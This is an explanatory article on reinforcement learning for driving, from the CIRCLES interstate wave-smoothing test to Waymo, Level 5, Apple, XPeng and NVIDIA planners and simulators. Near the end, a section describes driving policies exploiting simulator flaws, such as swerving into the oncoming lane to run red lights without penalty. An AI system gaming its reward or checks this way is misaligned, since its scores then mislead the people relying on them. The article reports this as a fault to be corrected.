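The RL cars were Nissan Rogues. Their RL policy had less control than the one in the pilot because it only adjusted the settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead at a set distance. The policy chose the maximum speed and one of three gap settings, equivalent to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, and the cruise control did the accelerating and braking.

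This arrangement let the project use far more cars and kept Nissan's safety functions in place. It also meant the policy no longer received the distance to the car ahead, only whether there was one within about 80 metres. Its other inputs were recent speeds and accelerations, the current cruise settings and the planner's targets. Below 60 mph (97 km/h), it also received the targets for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead.

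The deployed policy combined two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and the other for higher speeds. The low-speed network saved the most fuel in simulated waves, but it slowed the cars by 28% to 34% in free-flowing traffic. Switching to the other network at higher speeds prevented this slowdown.

The new reward again penalised fuel use, acceleration and bad gaps, but it also penalised the squared difference between the car's speed and the planner's target. The policy was therefore trained partly to match target speeds from the server.

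In simulation, with RL controlling 4% of cars, average fuel efficiency in a traffic wave rose from 37.9 miles per gallon to 46.0 or 49.2, depending on the planner. Hand-written controllers reached at most 44.6. But behind a bottleneck, the deployed RL policy got 34.6 miles per gallon and the best hand-written controller 35.3, compared with 33.6 without control. RL was better at damping waves in these tests, but each situation used only one recorded drive for the lead car.

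### Which cars ran RL, and for how long

Jang and colleagues kept a log of the week:

| Date | Main fleet | Smaller test group | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 November | Over 80 Nissans on ordinary adaptive cruise control | 5 Nissans with RL | Delayed commands, faulty planner data |
| Tuesday 15 November | None, because of bad weather | 8 Nissans with RL | None listed |
| Wednesday 16 November | Over 80 Nissans with RL | 10 Nissans with RL | Planner offline for about 10 minutes |
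| Thursday 17 November | Over 80 Nissans with RL | 10 Nissans with RL | Planner slow or unresponsive |
| Friday 18 November | 100 Nissans with RL | None | None listed |

So the main fleet ran RL on three mornings, and only Friday passed without a reported fault. Driving usually lasted from 6:30 to 9:30, so each car drove under RL for at most nine hours. The actual figure must be lower, because the cars used the policy only when driving west, towards Nashville, and used ordinary cruise control on the way back. Jang and colleagues give no total for RL driving. The whole fleet, including cars without RL, drove for 1,022 hours and covered 22,752 miles.

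The number of RL cars is also slightly uncertain. Jang's thesis, *From Simulation to the Real World*, reports 100 RL-enabled vehicles, which agrees with Friday's entry in the log. But Hayat and colleagues describe a RAV4 with a hand-written controller as one of the 100, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* refers to various control algorithms. The figure of 100 RL cars may be rounded, or the fleet may have changed from day to day.

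The engineers changed the software around the policy during the week, though their log has no record of retraining. On Monday, the requested speed jumped to 59 mph when a car came to a complete stop. The final software limited the request to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed, and always to between 20 and 73 mph, so a stationary car would request 20 mph. An error in ordinary code can thus make a frozen policy dangerous.

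The project recruited drivers through a public announcement. Of 702 people who responded, 170 attended a training session, and up to 100 drove at a time. The drivers steered throughout, so the trial automated much less of the driving than a robotaxi does.

### What the cameras recorded

A system of 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the interstate. It produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, although many were fragments and the average track lasted only 18 seconds. The researchers estimated fuel use from the slope of the road and each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration.

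Jang and colleagues could not observe what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars, so they grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three days. The closer vehicles had less varied speeds and burned less fuel per unit of time.

On Friday, the team also measured how widely speeds and accelerations varied in slower traffic. The result was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. On a graph of speed against acceleration, the data for the nearer group covered about 16% less area, since the measure grows with the square of that area.

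These results fit the idea that the cars damped waves, but lower speed could also explain the fuel result, because vehicles near a controlled car drove more slowly on average. If they travelled at 9 metres per second and burned 0.9 gallons an hour, while vehicles further back travelled at 10 and burned 1, they would burn 10% less per hour but the same amount per mile. This difference between fuel per hour and fuel per mile is also why the reward favoured stopping when it had no gap penalty.

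The two groups may also have been in different traffic to begin with. Drivers could switch the system off, and cruise control can disengage when another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes sharply, so the system was probably more likely to be active where traffic was already calm. In that case, the vehicles behind controlled cars would drive more smoothly even if the policy had no effect.

### How much credit belongs to RL

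The clearest evidence of a damped wave on the interstate comes from a car that did not use RL. On Wednesday morning, Hayat and colleagues drove a RAV4 whose controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One kept the RAV4 far enough back to stop if the car ahead braked hard, one moved it towards a target speed, and one responded gently to changes in the speed of the car ahead.

The variance of speeds was 19.6 among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the RAV4 and 52% lower, at 9.4, among those up to 400 metres behind. The standard deviation was 31% lower, a smaller reduction than the 50% to 81% on the circular track. The wave continued in a lane without the RAV4. Behind the RAV4, the oscillations began to return after about 600 metres, and the variance among vehicles up to 1,400 metres behind was 5% higher than among those ahead.

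The size of the effect is uncertain because this was one car and one wave. But the comparison follows a single wave past a single car, which makes it more convincing than the averages for the RL fleet. It also shows that a hand-written controller may be enough. The fading effect fits the earlier example, in which a halved disturbance returns to about its original size after 14 drivers each amplify it by 5%. Hayat and colleagues expected 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around each controlled car, which is enough for waves to grow again.

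Even if the RL fleet smoothed traffic, the planner or Nissan's cruise control might have caused part of the improvement. Hayat and colleagues report that the planner itself used RL to assess speed plans, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the policy in the cars.

Monday is the most natural comparison, because most cars of the same kind were using ordinary cruise control. Jang and colleagues found that speeds varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday. But they say traffic differs too much from day to day for such comparisons to measure the effect on fuel use. Tuesday had bad weather, and although the researchers treat it as a day without controlled cars, their log lists eight cars using RL.

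*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday camera recordings made on the same stretch in 2024. These could help show how much ordinary mornings vary. To isolate RL's contribution, however, researchers would need to switch the cars at random between RL, a hand-written controller and ordinary cruise control over many mornings, using the same planner throughout. The 2022 test was too short for that, and its results do not support any particular figure for the fuel RL saved on the interstate.

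## Imitation combined with reinforcement learning in company planners, 2021 to 2023

CIRCLES researchers rewrote their reward several times, even though their cars only had to choose a speed. A planner for city streets also has to pass parked vans, give way at junctions and turn without alarming its passengers, which is much harder to express as a reward. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Waymo and at Level 5, the self-driving division that Lyft sold to Toyota's Woven Planet in 2021, tried to teach planners most of this from recordings of human drivers. They used RL, or methods borrowed from it, to correct what planners learn badly from recordings.

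### What imitation misses

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few dangerous situations. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, looked through a random sample of Waymo's data. In about half of the scenes, Waymo's car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect it. Training on more of the same data barely helped, as an imitation planner collided in 1.50% of tests when trained on a random tenth of the scenes and in 1.46% when trained on all of them.

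Imitation also works poorly close to an obstacle. It treats a path 10 centimetres to the left of the human's as the same error as one 10 centimetres to the right, even if the right-hand path clips a parked car. RL can penalise the collision directly. But a policy that learns only from penalties is not trained to drive as other people expect, and it may slow down in the middle of a junction.

### Adding imitation to the actor's objective

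Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a Waymo policy with both methods. They started from *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a relative of the algorithm in Wayve's 2018 car. Its actor produces a range of possible actions and earns a bonus, H, for keeping that range wide, which makes it explore. Lu and colleagues added an imitation term:

maximise E_π[Q(s, a) + H] + λ E_D[log π(a|s)]

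The first average is over situations the policy reaches in the simulator, and Q is the critic's estimate of future reward. The second is over the human recordings, D, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the action the human took. The logarithm of this probability rises as the policy becomes more like the human, and the weight λ sets how much this imitation term counts. In practice, the program alternated between the two, with one imitation update for every eight RL updates.

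The reward covers only two dangers. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, then

collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

The collision penalty is 0 at a distance of a metre or more, −0.5 at half a metre and −1 at contact. The penalty for leaving the road is 0 when the car is at least a metre inside the edge, −1 at the edge, and −2 when a metre or more outside. The reward has no terms for speed, comfort, traffic lights or courtesy, so the policy has to learn these from the recordings.

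Lu and colleagues also tried a sparser reward of −1 whenever the car hit something or left the road, but the graded reward led to fewer failures.

### When the two terms disagree

Suppose a delivery van is parked at the roadside, and the human drivers in the recordings passed such vans with half a metre of clearance. To keep the calculation short, let the policy choose only its average clearance, m, with a fixed spread of 10 centimetres.

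Passing the van takes one second, or 15 decisions at the recordings' rate. Each decision costs 1 − m while m is below 1 metre. With Waymo's discount factor of 0.92, the total is about 8.9(1 − m). For a bell-shaped spread of 0.1 metres, the imitation term is −50(m − 0.5)² plus a constant. The policy therefore maximises

−8.9(1 − m) − 50λ(m − 0.5)²

The best clearance is m = 0.5 + 0.089/λ, up to the limit of about a metre at which the penalty disappears.

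| Weight λ | Clearance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 m |
| 0.3 | 0.80 m |
| 0.18 or less | about 1 m |

On a narrow street, the car may have only half a metre of clearance when passing the van. Passing then incurs a penalty of about 4.5, while stopping well short of the van incurs none, so RL alone would favour waiting behind it indefinitely. The imitation term leads the car to pass because the human drivers in the recordings did. If few recordings resemble the scene, imitation has little influence and the car's behaviour depends mainly on the reward.

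Lu and colleagues had no theory for weighting the imitation and reinforcement learning terms, so they tried different settings and found that a balance between the two worked best. They list the choice of weight among the method's limitations.

### Selecting hard scenes

Waymo's recordings covered more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues divided them into ten-second scenes, 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. In the simulator, the policy controlled Waymo's car while all other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements.

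To find hard scenes, Lu and colleagues used a model developed by Bronstein and colleagues. Waymo routinely runs its experimental planners through recorded scenes in simulation, which produces many collisions and near misses. The model learned from 5,600 of these failures and 80,000 uneventful runs, and it predicts from a recording how likely a planner is to fail. Using the model takes much less computing than simulating every scene. The team applied it to a separate set of four million scenes and picked out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

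They compared the combined method with behaviour cloning, SAC without imitation, and MGAIL, which also imitates human driving but trains in the simulator. In MGAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from a human's, and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable.

The table gives the percentage of test scenes in which the car hit something or left the road. Each policy learned from the hardest 10% of training scenes, and the figures are averages of three training runs. The last column compares how far the car and the human driver travelled on the full test set.

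| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and SAC combined | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

In the hardest group, the combined policy failed 38% less often than MGAIL, in about 31 of 1,200 scenes instead of 51. MGAIL is a more demanding comparison than cloning because its training also covered recovery from its own mistakes, though that training included no explicit penalty for collisions.

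On the full test set, MGAIL did better than the combined policy. The difference was larger when both learned from all the training scenes, with failure rates of 2.48% for MGAIL and 3.35% for the combined policy. RL helped in rare and dangerous scenes, as intended, but may have made ordinary driving slightly worse. It also made the car slower. A small reward for progress corrected much of the slowness without causing many more failures, but a large one made the driving less safe.

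Every method failed more often on the full test set than on the hardest half, but the full set came from different recordings, so the columns do not form a single scale of difficulty. All the rates are far too high for a car without a driver. The combined policy failed in 2.81% of ten-second scenes, which would mean about one failure every six minutes.

### Urban Driver's closed-loop imitation

At Level 5, Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Driver*, used a tool from RL for pure imitation. Their policy practised in a simulator, but its main version had no penalty for collisions. The cost L at each step was the difference between the car's position and heading and the human's, and training minimised

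J(π) = E[L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …]

with γ = 0.8. Plain cloning judges each decision separately. Here a steering error also counts through the steps that follow it. If it puts the car 10 centimetres off the human's path and the policy never corrects it, the cost over 12 steps adds up to about 47 instead of 10.

Mobileye's policy gradient had to estimate the effect of each action from noisy episode totals. Scheel and colleagues avoided this noise with a *differentiable* simulator. Every step in it is a formula, so the program can trace backwards through the steps to calculate how a small change in one command would alter all later positions. Each practice drive lasted 32 steps, and training ignored the first 20, so the policy learned from positions it had drifted into by itself.

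The team trained the network on 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto, California, and tested it in 25 hours of other recorded scenes. A failure was a collision or a deviation of more than two metres from the human driver's path. The team also counted each moment when acceleration exceeded 3 metres per second squared.

| Method | Failures per 1,000 miles | Strong accelerations per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
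| Behaviour cloning | 3,091 | 93,000 |
| Cloning with added disturbances | 567 | 203,000 |
| Practice in the simulator, without tracing effects between steps | 341 | 595,000 |
| Urban Driver | 260 | 637,000 |

Urban Driver stayed closest to the human's path and gave the roughest ride. Its simulator allowed any correction, however abrupt, and its training objective measured only the car's position. Whether imitation produces a comfortable ride therefore depends on what the training objective compares.

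In further tests, the researchers added penalties for acceleration and collisions, an approach they describe as blending imitation with RL. These versions ignored only five steps at the start of each drive, so they performed much worse overall. A collision penalty reduced Urban Driver's collisions from 2,055 to 765 per 1,000 miles. Making the penalty ten times as large reduced them only to 669 and nearly doubled the strong accelerations. With the smaller penalty, cloning with disturbances had 264 collisions per 1,000 miles. The closed-loop method was better at trading accuracy for comfort, but it showed no advantage in avoiding collisions in these tests.

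The team tested the policy in a Ford Fusion on a private track that was not in the training data. The scenarios were deliberately challenging and involved other road users. The car stopped at a red light, then crossed the junction when the light turned green. The test shows that the planner could work with a real car's sensors in an unfamiliar place. Scheel and colleagues report no distance or intervention rate for the test, so its results cannot be compared with the failure rates in simulation.

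### Traffic that does not react

Both companies trained their policies among recorded cars that did not react to the policy. If a policy drives 1 metre per second slower than the human did, it is five metres behind the human's position after five seconds. A recorded car that was following five metres behind will then run into it, whereas a real driver would probably have braked.

Lu and colleagues used short scenes to limit this problem, and the imitation term helped by keeping the car near its recorded path. They also sorted 40 failures of the combined policy by cause. In 15 of them, another vehicle hit the policy's car because the policy's car had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. Some of the combined policy's measured failures may therefore be artefacts. But a collision from behind can also be the policy's fault. In one scene, a car controlled by SAC slowed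 down in the middle of a junction and the car behind ran into it.

The same analysis found seven collisions in which the combined policy strayed into another lane or merged badly, while MGAIL had none. The reward penalises straying to the edge of the road but not into the wrong lane, so such mistakes would be expected if RL weakened behaviour that the policy had learned by imitation.

Making the other cars react does not automatically solve the problem. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) used Waymo's simulator *Waymax* to train RL policies among either recorded cars or cars that used a simple formula to brake behind obstacles. They then tested each policy in both kinds of traffic.

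| Traffic in training | Traffic in test | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | 8.7% |
| Recorded | Reacting | 4.9% |
| Reacting | Recorded | 25.2% |
| Reacting | Reacting | 6.5% |

Policies trained among reacting cars collided in a quarter of the scenes when the traffic no longer made way for them. Fu and colleagues think the policies came to rely on the other cars to brake. Recorded traffic has the opposite fault. A recorded car makes room for a merge only if it did so in the recording, so a policy trained in that traffic cannot learn to negotiate.

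These policies were rewarded only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and they drove 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the human in the same time. Lu and colleagues' SAC policy, which also had no reward for progress, covered only 71% of the human's distance. When neither the reward nor imitation determines the speed, small differences in training can make a policy drive faster or slower than the human.

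Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replaying recorded traffic insufficient because the surrounding cars do not react to what the vehicle does, and describes realistic reactions as essential for using RL.

### Faults in published rewards

A reward with few terms leaves much of the driving behavior to be learned by imitation, but rewards with more terms have their own problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on RL for driving, including Wayve's 2018 paper. They developed eight checks for faults in a reward, and several of the checks need no trained policy.

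In one check, Knox and colleagues compared the scores that reward functions give to a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and to a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores rated the crash higher.

Another check is to calculate how many crashes a reward function tolerates before driving scores no better than staying parked. Suppose a completed 10 km trip scores 100, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −900, and staying parked scores 0. Driving then breaks even at nine completed trips for every crash, or one crash every 95 km. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have tolerated a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

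One defence of mild penalties is that an untrained policy may learn never to move if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a reasonably good policy, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves. Imitation can provide such a starting policy.

Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of the outcome. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In all eight cases where researchers explained their reward design, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only for the algorithm and scenes used in the tuning. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still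 paid too little attention to the design stage.

Lu and colleagues' reward passes the parked-car check only because it gives no points for driving. It can also penalise a brief collision less than careful driving. A car that brushes against another over three decisions, at distances of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 metres, loses 2 points, while a car that carefully passes a row of parked cars at half a metre for one second loses 7.5 points before discounting. The speed of the collision doesn't affect the penalty. The imitation term can compensate where humans have shown how to pass safely, but the hardest scenes have the fewest examples.

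### What ran in the companies' cars

Level 5 put a learned planner on public roads, but the planner relied on imitation and hand-written rules. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 300 hours of human driving and added a safety wrapper that checked each planned path for collisions, traffic violations and movements the car could not make. If a path failed, the wrapper replaced it with the most similar one that passed. In simulation, the wrapper cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, but the car drove too timidly about 30% more often.

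The system then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the wrapper was in control about 7.9% of the time. The simulated rate implies fewer than one collision in that distance, so the test was too short to confirm the improvement. Vitelli and colleagues mention RL only as a possible future addition.

In November 2021, Niendorf and Agon announced in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that a learned planner had become the default in the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto. They describe training the planner on human driving and adding a rule-based second layer, as in SafetyNet. *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan* (2022) reports a later test in Palo Alto without rule-based planners. Its video includes stretches of dense traffic with no interventions, but these are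 selected clips.

Waymo's *Learning to Drive Beyond Pure Imitation* (2018) describes an earlier trial of a learned planner in a real car at the company's private test facility. But Lu and colleagues tested their combined policy only in simulation and reported no use in Waymo's vehicles. In a post about its robotaxis, Waymo (2023) called machine learning the backbone of its driving system but did not mention RL. Waymo wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that RL in a simulator helps train the software that drives its cars, and that new versions go on the road only after passing its safety review.

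## Reinforcement learning in reconstructed and generated worlds, 2024 to 2026

Waymo's 2022 planner trained among recorded cars that did not react to it, and it used the positions of other road users instead of camera images. Simulators have since improved on both points, though seldom on both at once. Some run fast enough for every simulated car to learn. Others produce images realistic enough to train a network that drives from cameras. Both kinds keep the mistakes of early training in simulation, so companies can use RL more without letting a car explore on the road.

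### Self-play with simple shapes

In *self-play*, a program practises with copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied this to driving at Apple. Their simulator, Gigaflow, draws no pictures. A car is a rectangle with a position, a direction and a speed, and a road is a set of points. Training works as follows:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users on a randomly distorted version of one of eight maps.
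2. Each road user gets a destination and its own reward weights. Running a red light may cost one driver a lot and another almost nothing.
3. One network controls all of them, including cyclists and pedestrians. It receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it can't know in advance whether an approaching car will stop.
4. PPO, the algorithm from the Interstate 24 pilot, updates the network with everyone's experience.

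Once the policy drives reasonably well, most decisions turn out about as the critic predicted, so training on them improves the policy little. Gigaflow therefore discards up to 80% of the data. Wayve used prioritised replay in its Twizy for much the same purpose.

Eight graphics processors simulate 42 years of driving per hour, and a full training run covers 1.6 billion km in less than ten days. At that speed, the 79 years of merging in Mobileye's example would take about two hours. The 79,000 years needed to estimate a crash probability of one in a billion would still take 11 weeks per estimate. A faster simulator would shorten that time, but it would still measure crashes only in simulated traffic.

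The policy was trained without human driving data, yet it beat the best specialised programs on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. It collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged it at fault in only five of these. In most of the others, a benchmark car drove into it or the scene began with a collision. The researchers were assessing their own work, but they published videos of the infractions.

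In a long simulation, their policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The result is hard to interpret because every other driver in that simulation was a copy of the same policy, with its reward weights set to favour safety, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances. It shows that copies of the policy can drive safely together under those conditions. The researchers say that any claim about real roads would first require transferring the policy to a real car.

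In self-play, copies of a driving policy can settle on habits that human drivers don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence as one of the main challenges for using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for behaving like a model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) instead add a small amount of human driving data.

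The other obstacle is perception. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensor can supply the exact information these policies receive. *DriveZero* trains a driving policy on exact positions and a separate network to interpret camera images, because simulation for RL directly on images takes too much computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses images in self-play but replaces RL with a method like the one Ross and colleagues used for their kart, in which an expert corrects the program's own driving.

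### Streets rebuilt from recordings

A network that drives from cameras needs pictures that change as it steers. *3D Gaussian splatting* provides them by representing a street as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs. A computer adjusts the blobs until the pictures they produce match a recording of the street. The computer can then draw the street from places the camera never was.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a driving network by RL. The team came from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driving systems. They first trained the network to recognise roads and vehicles and to imitate 2,000 hours of recorded human driving. They chose 4,305 risky scenes in dense traffic from these recordings, rebuilt each one, and set aside 337 for testing.

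In a rebuilt scene, the network chooses how the car moves over the next half second. The computer calculates the new position with a simple formula and draws what the cameras would see from there. The network loses points for hitting a moving road user or a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, or turning too far from its direction. Any of these ends the episode, partly because the images then become noisy.

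Training alternated between RL and further imitation. The researchers compared several mixtures:

| Last stage of training | Collisions | Strayed too far |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| 2 RL steps per imitation step | 13.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 RL steps per imitation step | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 8 RL steps per imitation step | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| RL only | 14.3% | 8.0% |

The best mixture collided in 30 of the 337 scenes (8.9%), compared with 77 for imitation alone, a difference too large to be luck. The difference between four and eight RL steps is only 12 collisions and could be chance, and the researchers picked the best mixture on the same scenes they used for the final result. The threefold reduction they reported as their main result is relative to VADv2, an earlier imitation system by many of the same researchers, which collided in 27.0% of scenes.

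RL also needed additional training objectives, which engineers designed to show the policy in which direction to correct itself. For example, after a collision with a vehicle ahead, one objective favoured all the braking actions, whichever action the policy had tried. Without these objectives the collision rate was 24.9%, no better than imitation. With them but without PPO it was 18.7%, so much of the improvement depended on the engineers' guidance.

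The other vehicles still repeated their recorded movements, as in Waymo's 2022 work. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with poor images of pedestrians and dark scenes. They tested the network in rebuilt scenes, so their results don't show how it would perform in a real car.

### Generated video that follows the car's actions

Streets reconstructed from recorded drives work only near the recorded path. *X-World* (2026), by the Chinese car maker XPeng, gives this as a reason to generate the camera images with a world model instead, much as Wayve's GAIA series does. XPeng uses its model to train VLA 2.0, a *vision-language-action model*, meaning a large network that combines image and language processing with driving commands.

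Each round of practice has four steps:

1. The policy receives a short history of images from all the car's cameras.
2. It chooses an action or a planned path, and a simulator moves the car accordingly.
3. The world model generates the next piece of video for every camera. Engineers can specify where other road users go or let the model decide.
4. The new images go back to the policy, and a reward for what happened guides the next update.

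The first version of XPeng's generator needed about 50 rounds of refinement per clip, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Further training cut that to four. Errors can also compound in the generator, because each new piece of video builds on earlier ones that may contain mistakes. XPeng therefore trained the generator on its own output, and it can now produce stable 24-second sequences.

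In one recording, a car waited behind a vehicle that turned out to be parked. In X-World, the policy could drive around it, and the model generated the views along the new path. XPeng's engineers also made a simulated cyclist dart out from behind a black car, a test they could hardly have run with a real cyclist. The policy stopped in time.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) reports how closely the generated world matches the real one. XPeng gave a driving policy both real and generated video of the same situations and measured how far apart its planned paths ended. The average distance was 20.9% smaller than with the previous version, but XPeng gives only this relative change, so the size of the remaining error is unknown. In a second test, reviewers compared how faithfully the two versions reproduced known driving failures. The new version did better in 19% of cases, worse in 3.6%, and about equally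 well in the rest.

These results describe the simulator. For the policy, XPeng reports only that the training process has run from start to finish and that its road testers noticed improvements, and it withholds the training details and road-test figures. XPeng's account is good evidence that a large car maker trains this way, but very weak evidence of how much the training helps.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes similar training at another Chinese car maker and a test on 1,000 simulated scenes. In one scene, the policy anticipated the movements of merging vehicles. Xiaomi's world model apparently generated both the training and the test scenes. If so, the test can't expose errors common to both.

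### Reinforcement learning as the last stage of training

XPeng and the RAD team both started with a network that could already drive. Developers of language models work in the same order, first training a network to imitate text and then using RL to favour better answers. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes in some detail how to apply this approach to driving.

Alpamayo-R1 receives camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and plans the next six seconds. NVIDIA started with a model that could already answer questions about images and video, and taught it to plan paths using a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. The company then trained the model to imitate explanations, most of them written by other AI models, that were attached to 700,000 video segments, and finally applied RL.

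The RL method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), needs no critic. The model produces several answers for the same scene, and training compares them with each other. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ and the group's average is r̄, then

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

weight of answer i = exp(βAᵢ) / [exp(βA₁) + exp(βA₂) + …]

Training makes each answer more probable in proportion to its weight, and β sets how strongly the weights favour the best one. Suppose the car is catching up with a cyclist and the model proposes four plans:

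| Plan | Reward | Weight with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down, then pass with plenty of room | 1.0 | 44% |
| Pass with plenty of room at full speed | 0.6 | 30% |
| Stay behind | 0.4 | 24% |
| Pass too close and hit the cyclist | −2.0 | 2% |

With equal weights, each plan would have 25%. The probabilities of all possible plans must add up to 1, so as the first two plans become more likely, the last tends to become less likely. If all four plans had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the scene. Another term penalises the model for moving far from its imitation-trained version, much as Waymo's imitation term kept its planner close to human driving.

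NVIDIA's reward has three parts. Another AI model grades the explanation from 0 to 5. A set of rules checks whether the planned movement matches the explanation. The third part penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the path the human took.

The model proposes a six-second plan, gets a score against the recorded scene, and moves on to another scene. Unlike a policy in RAD or X-World, it never continues from the position its plan would have put it in. Training this way takes less computation, but the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

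The results come from a small, 500-million-parameter version of the model. A close encounter here means the plan would have brought the car too near another road user.

| Training | Average distance from human path | Grade for explanation | Plan matches explanation | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| RL, explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
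| RL, explanation and matching rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| RL, all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, the explanations improved but the driving plans matched them less often, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee good driving. Close encounters fell by nearly half when the reward penalised them. NVIDIA measured this drop on the full set of scenes with explanations, which also supplied training examples, so the gain may be smaller in new places.

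The abstract also reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in a closed-loop simulator. These figures compare a model that writes explanations with one that doesn't, so they don't measure the effect of RL. The drop in close encounters is also tiny in absolute terms, from 4% (±3 percentage points) to 3% (±2) of 75 scenes.

NVIDIA then used the model to drive a test car through city streets without human intervention. The paper presents the drive as confirmation that the improvements in simulation carry over to the road. But it gives no distance and no comparison with the imitation-only model, so the drive mainly shows that the software can run in a real car. The software takes 99 milliseconds per decision, just under the usual limit of 100.

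### How policies exploit a simulator

RL reinforces any behaviour that raises a policy's score, including behaviour that relies on the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulated car can brake from 50 km/h to a stop in 10 metres, but the real car needs 12. A policy that starts braking 11 metres from a queue saves time in the simulator, but on a real road it would hit the last car in the queue.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as *exploitable* if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when there are many possible policies. It also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead to plan within which a relaxed version of exploitability can't occur.

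Choosing the policy that scores highest in a simulator also tends to overstate how well it will perform in reality, even if the simulator's errors are random. If 1,000 policies would all score 50 in reality and the simulator typically misjudges each by 2 points, the highest will score about 56 in the simulator and appear 6 points better than it is.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give some examples from practice. They followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run the policy in a real car. Early policies took bends at impossible speeds, because the simulated tyres never slipped. The researchers added a friction limit. With their lowest setting, 0.7, a car on a bend of 20-metre radius can hold its line up to

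√(0.7 × 9.81 × 20) = 11.7 metres per second, or 42 km/h

Above that speed, the simulated car now runs wide.

The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized the policy for crossing it. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, which had no line, and ran the red light without a penalty. The researchers found this in about 16% of the 110 violations they inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

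The researchers multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which they hid from the policies. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars respond in more complicated ways. Even with it, the two policies scored only 29 and 30 out of 100 on a CARLA test where Gigaflow had scored 93. They had practised for 57 and 630 simulated years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500, so their scores suggest that Apple's result is hard to reproduce with less training but don't refute it.

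### Keeping the simulator honest

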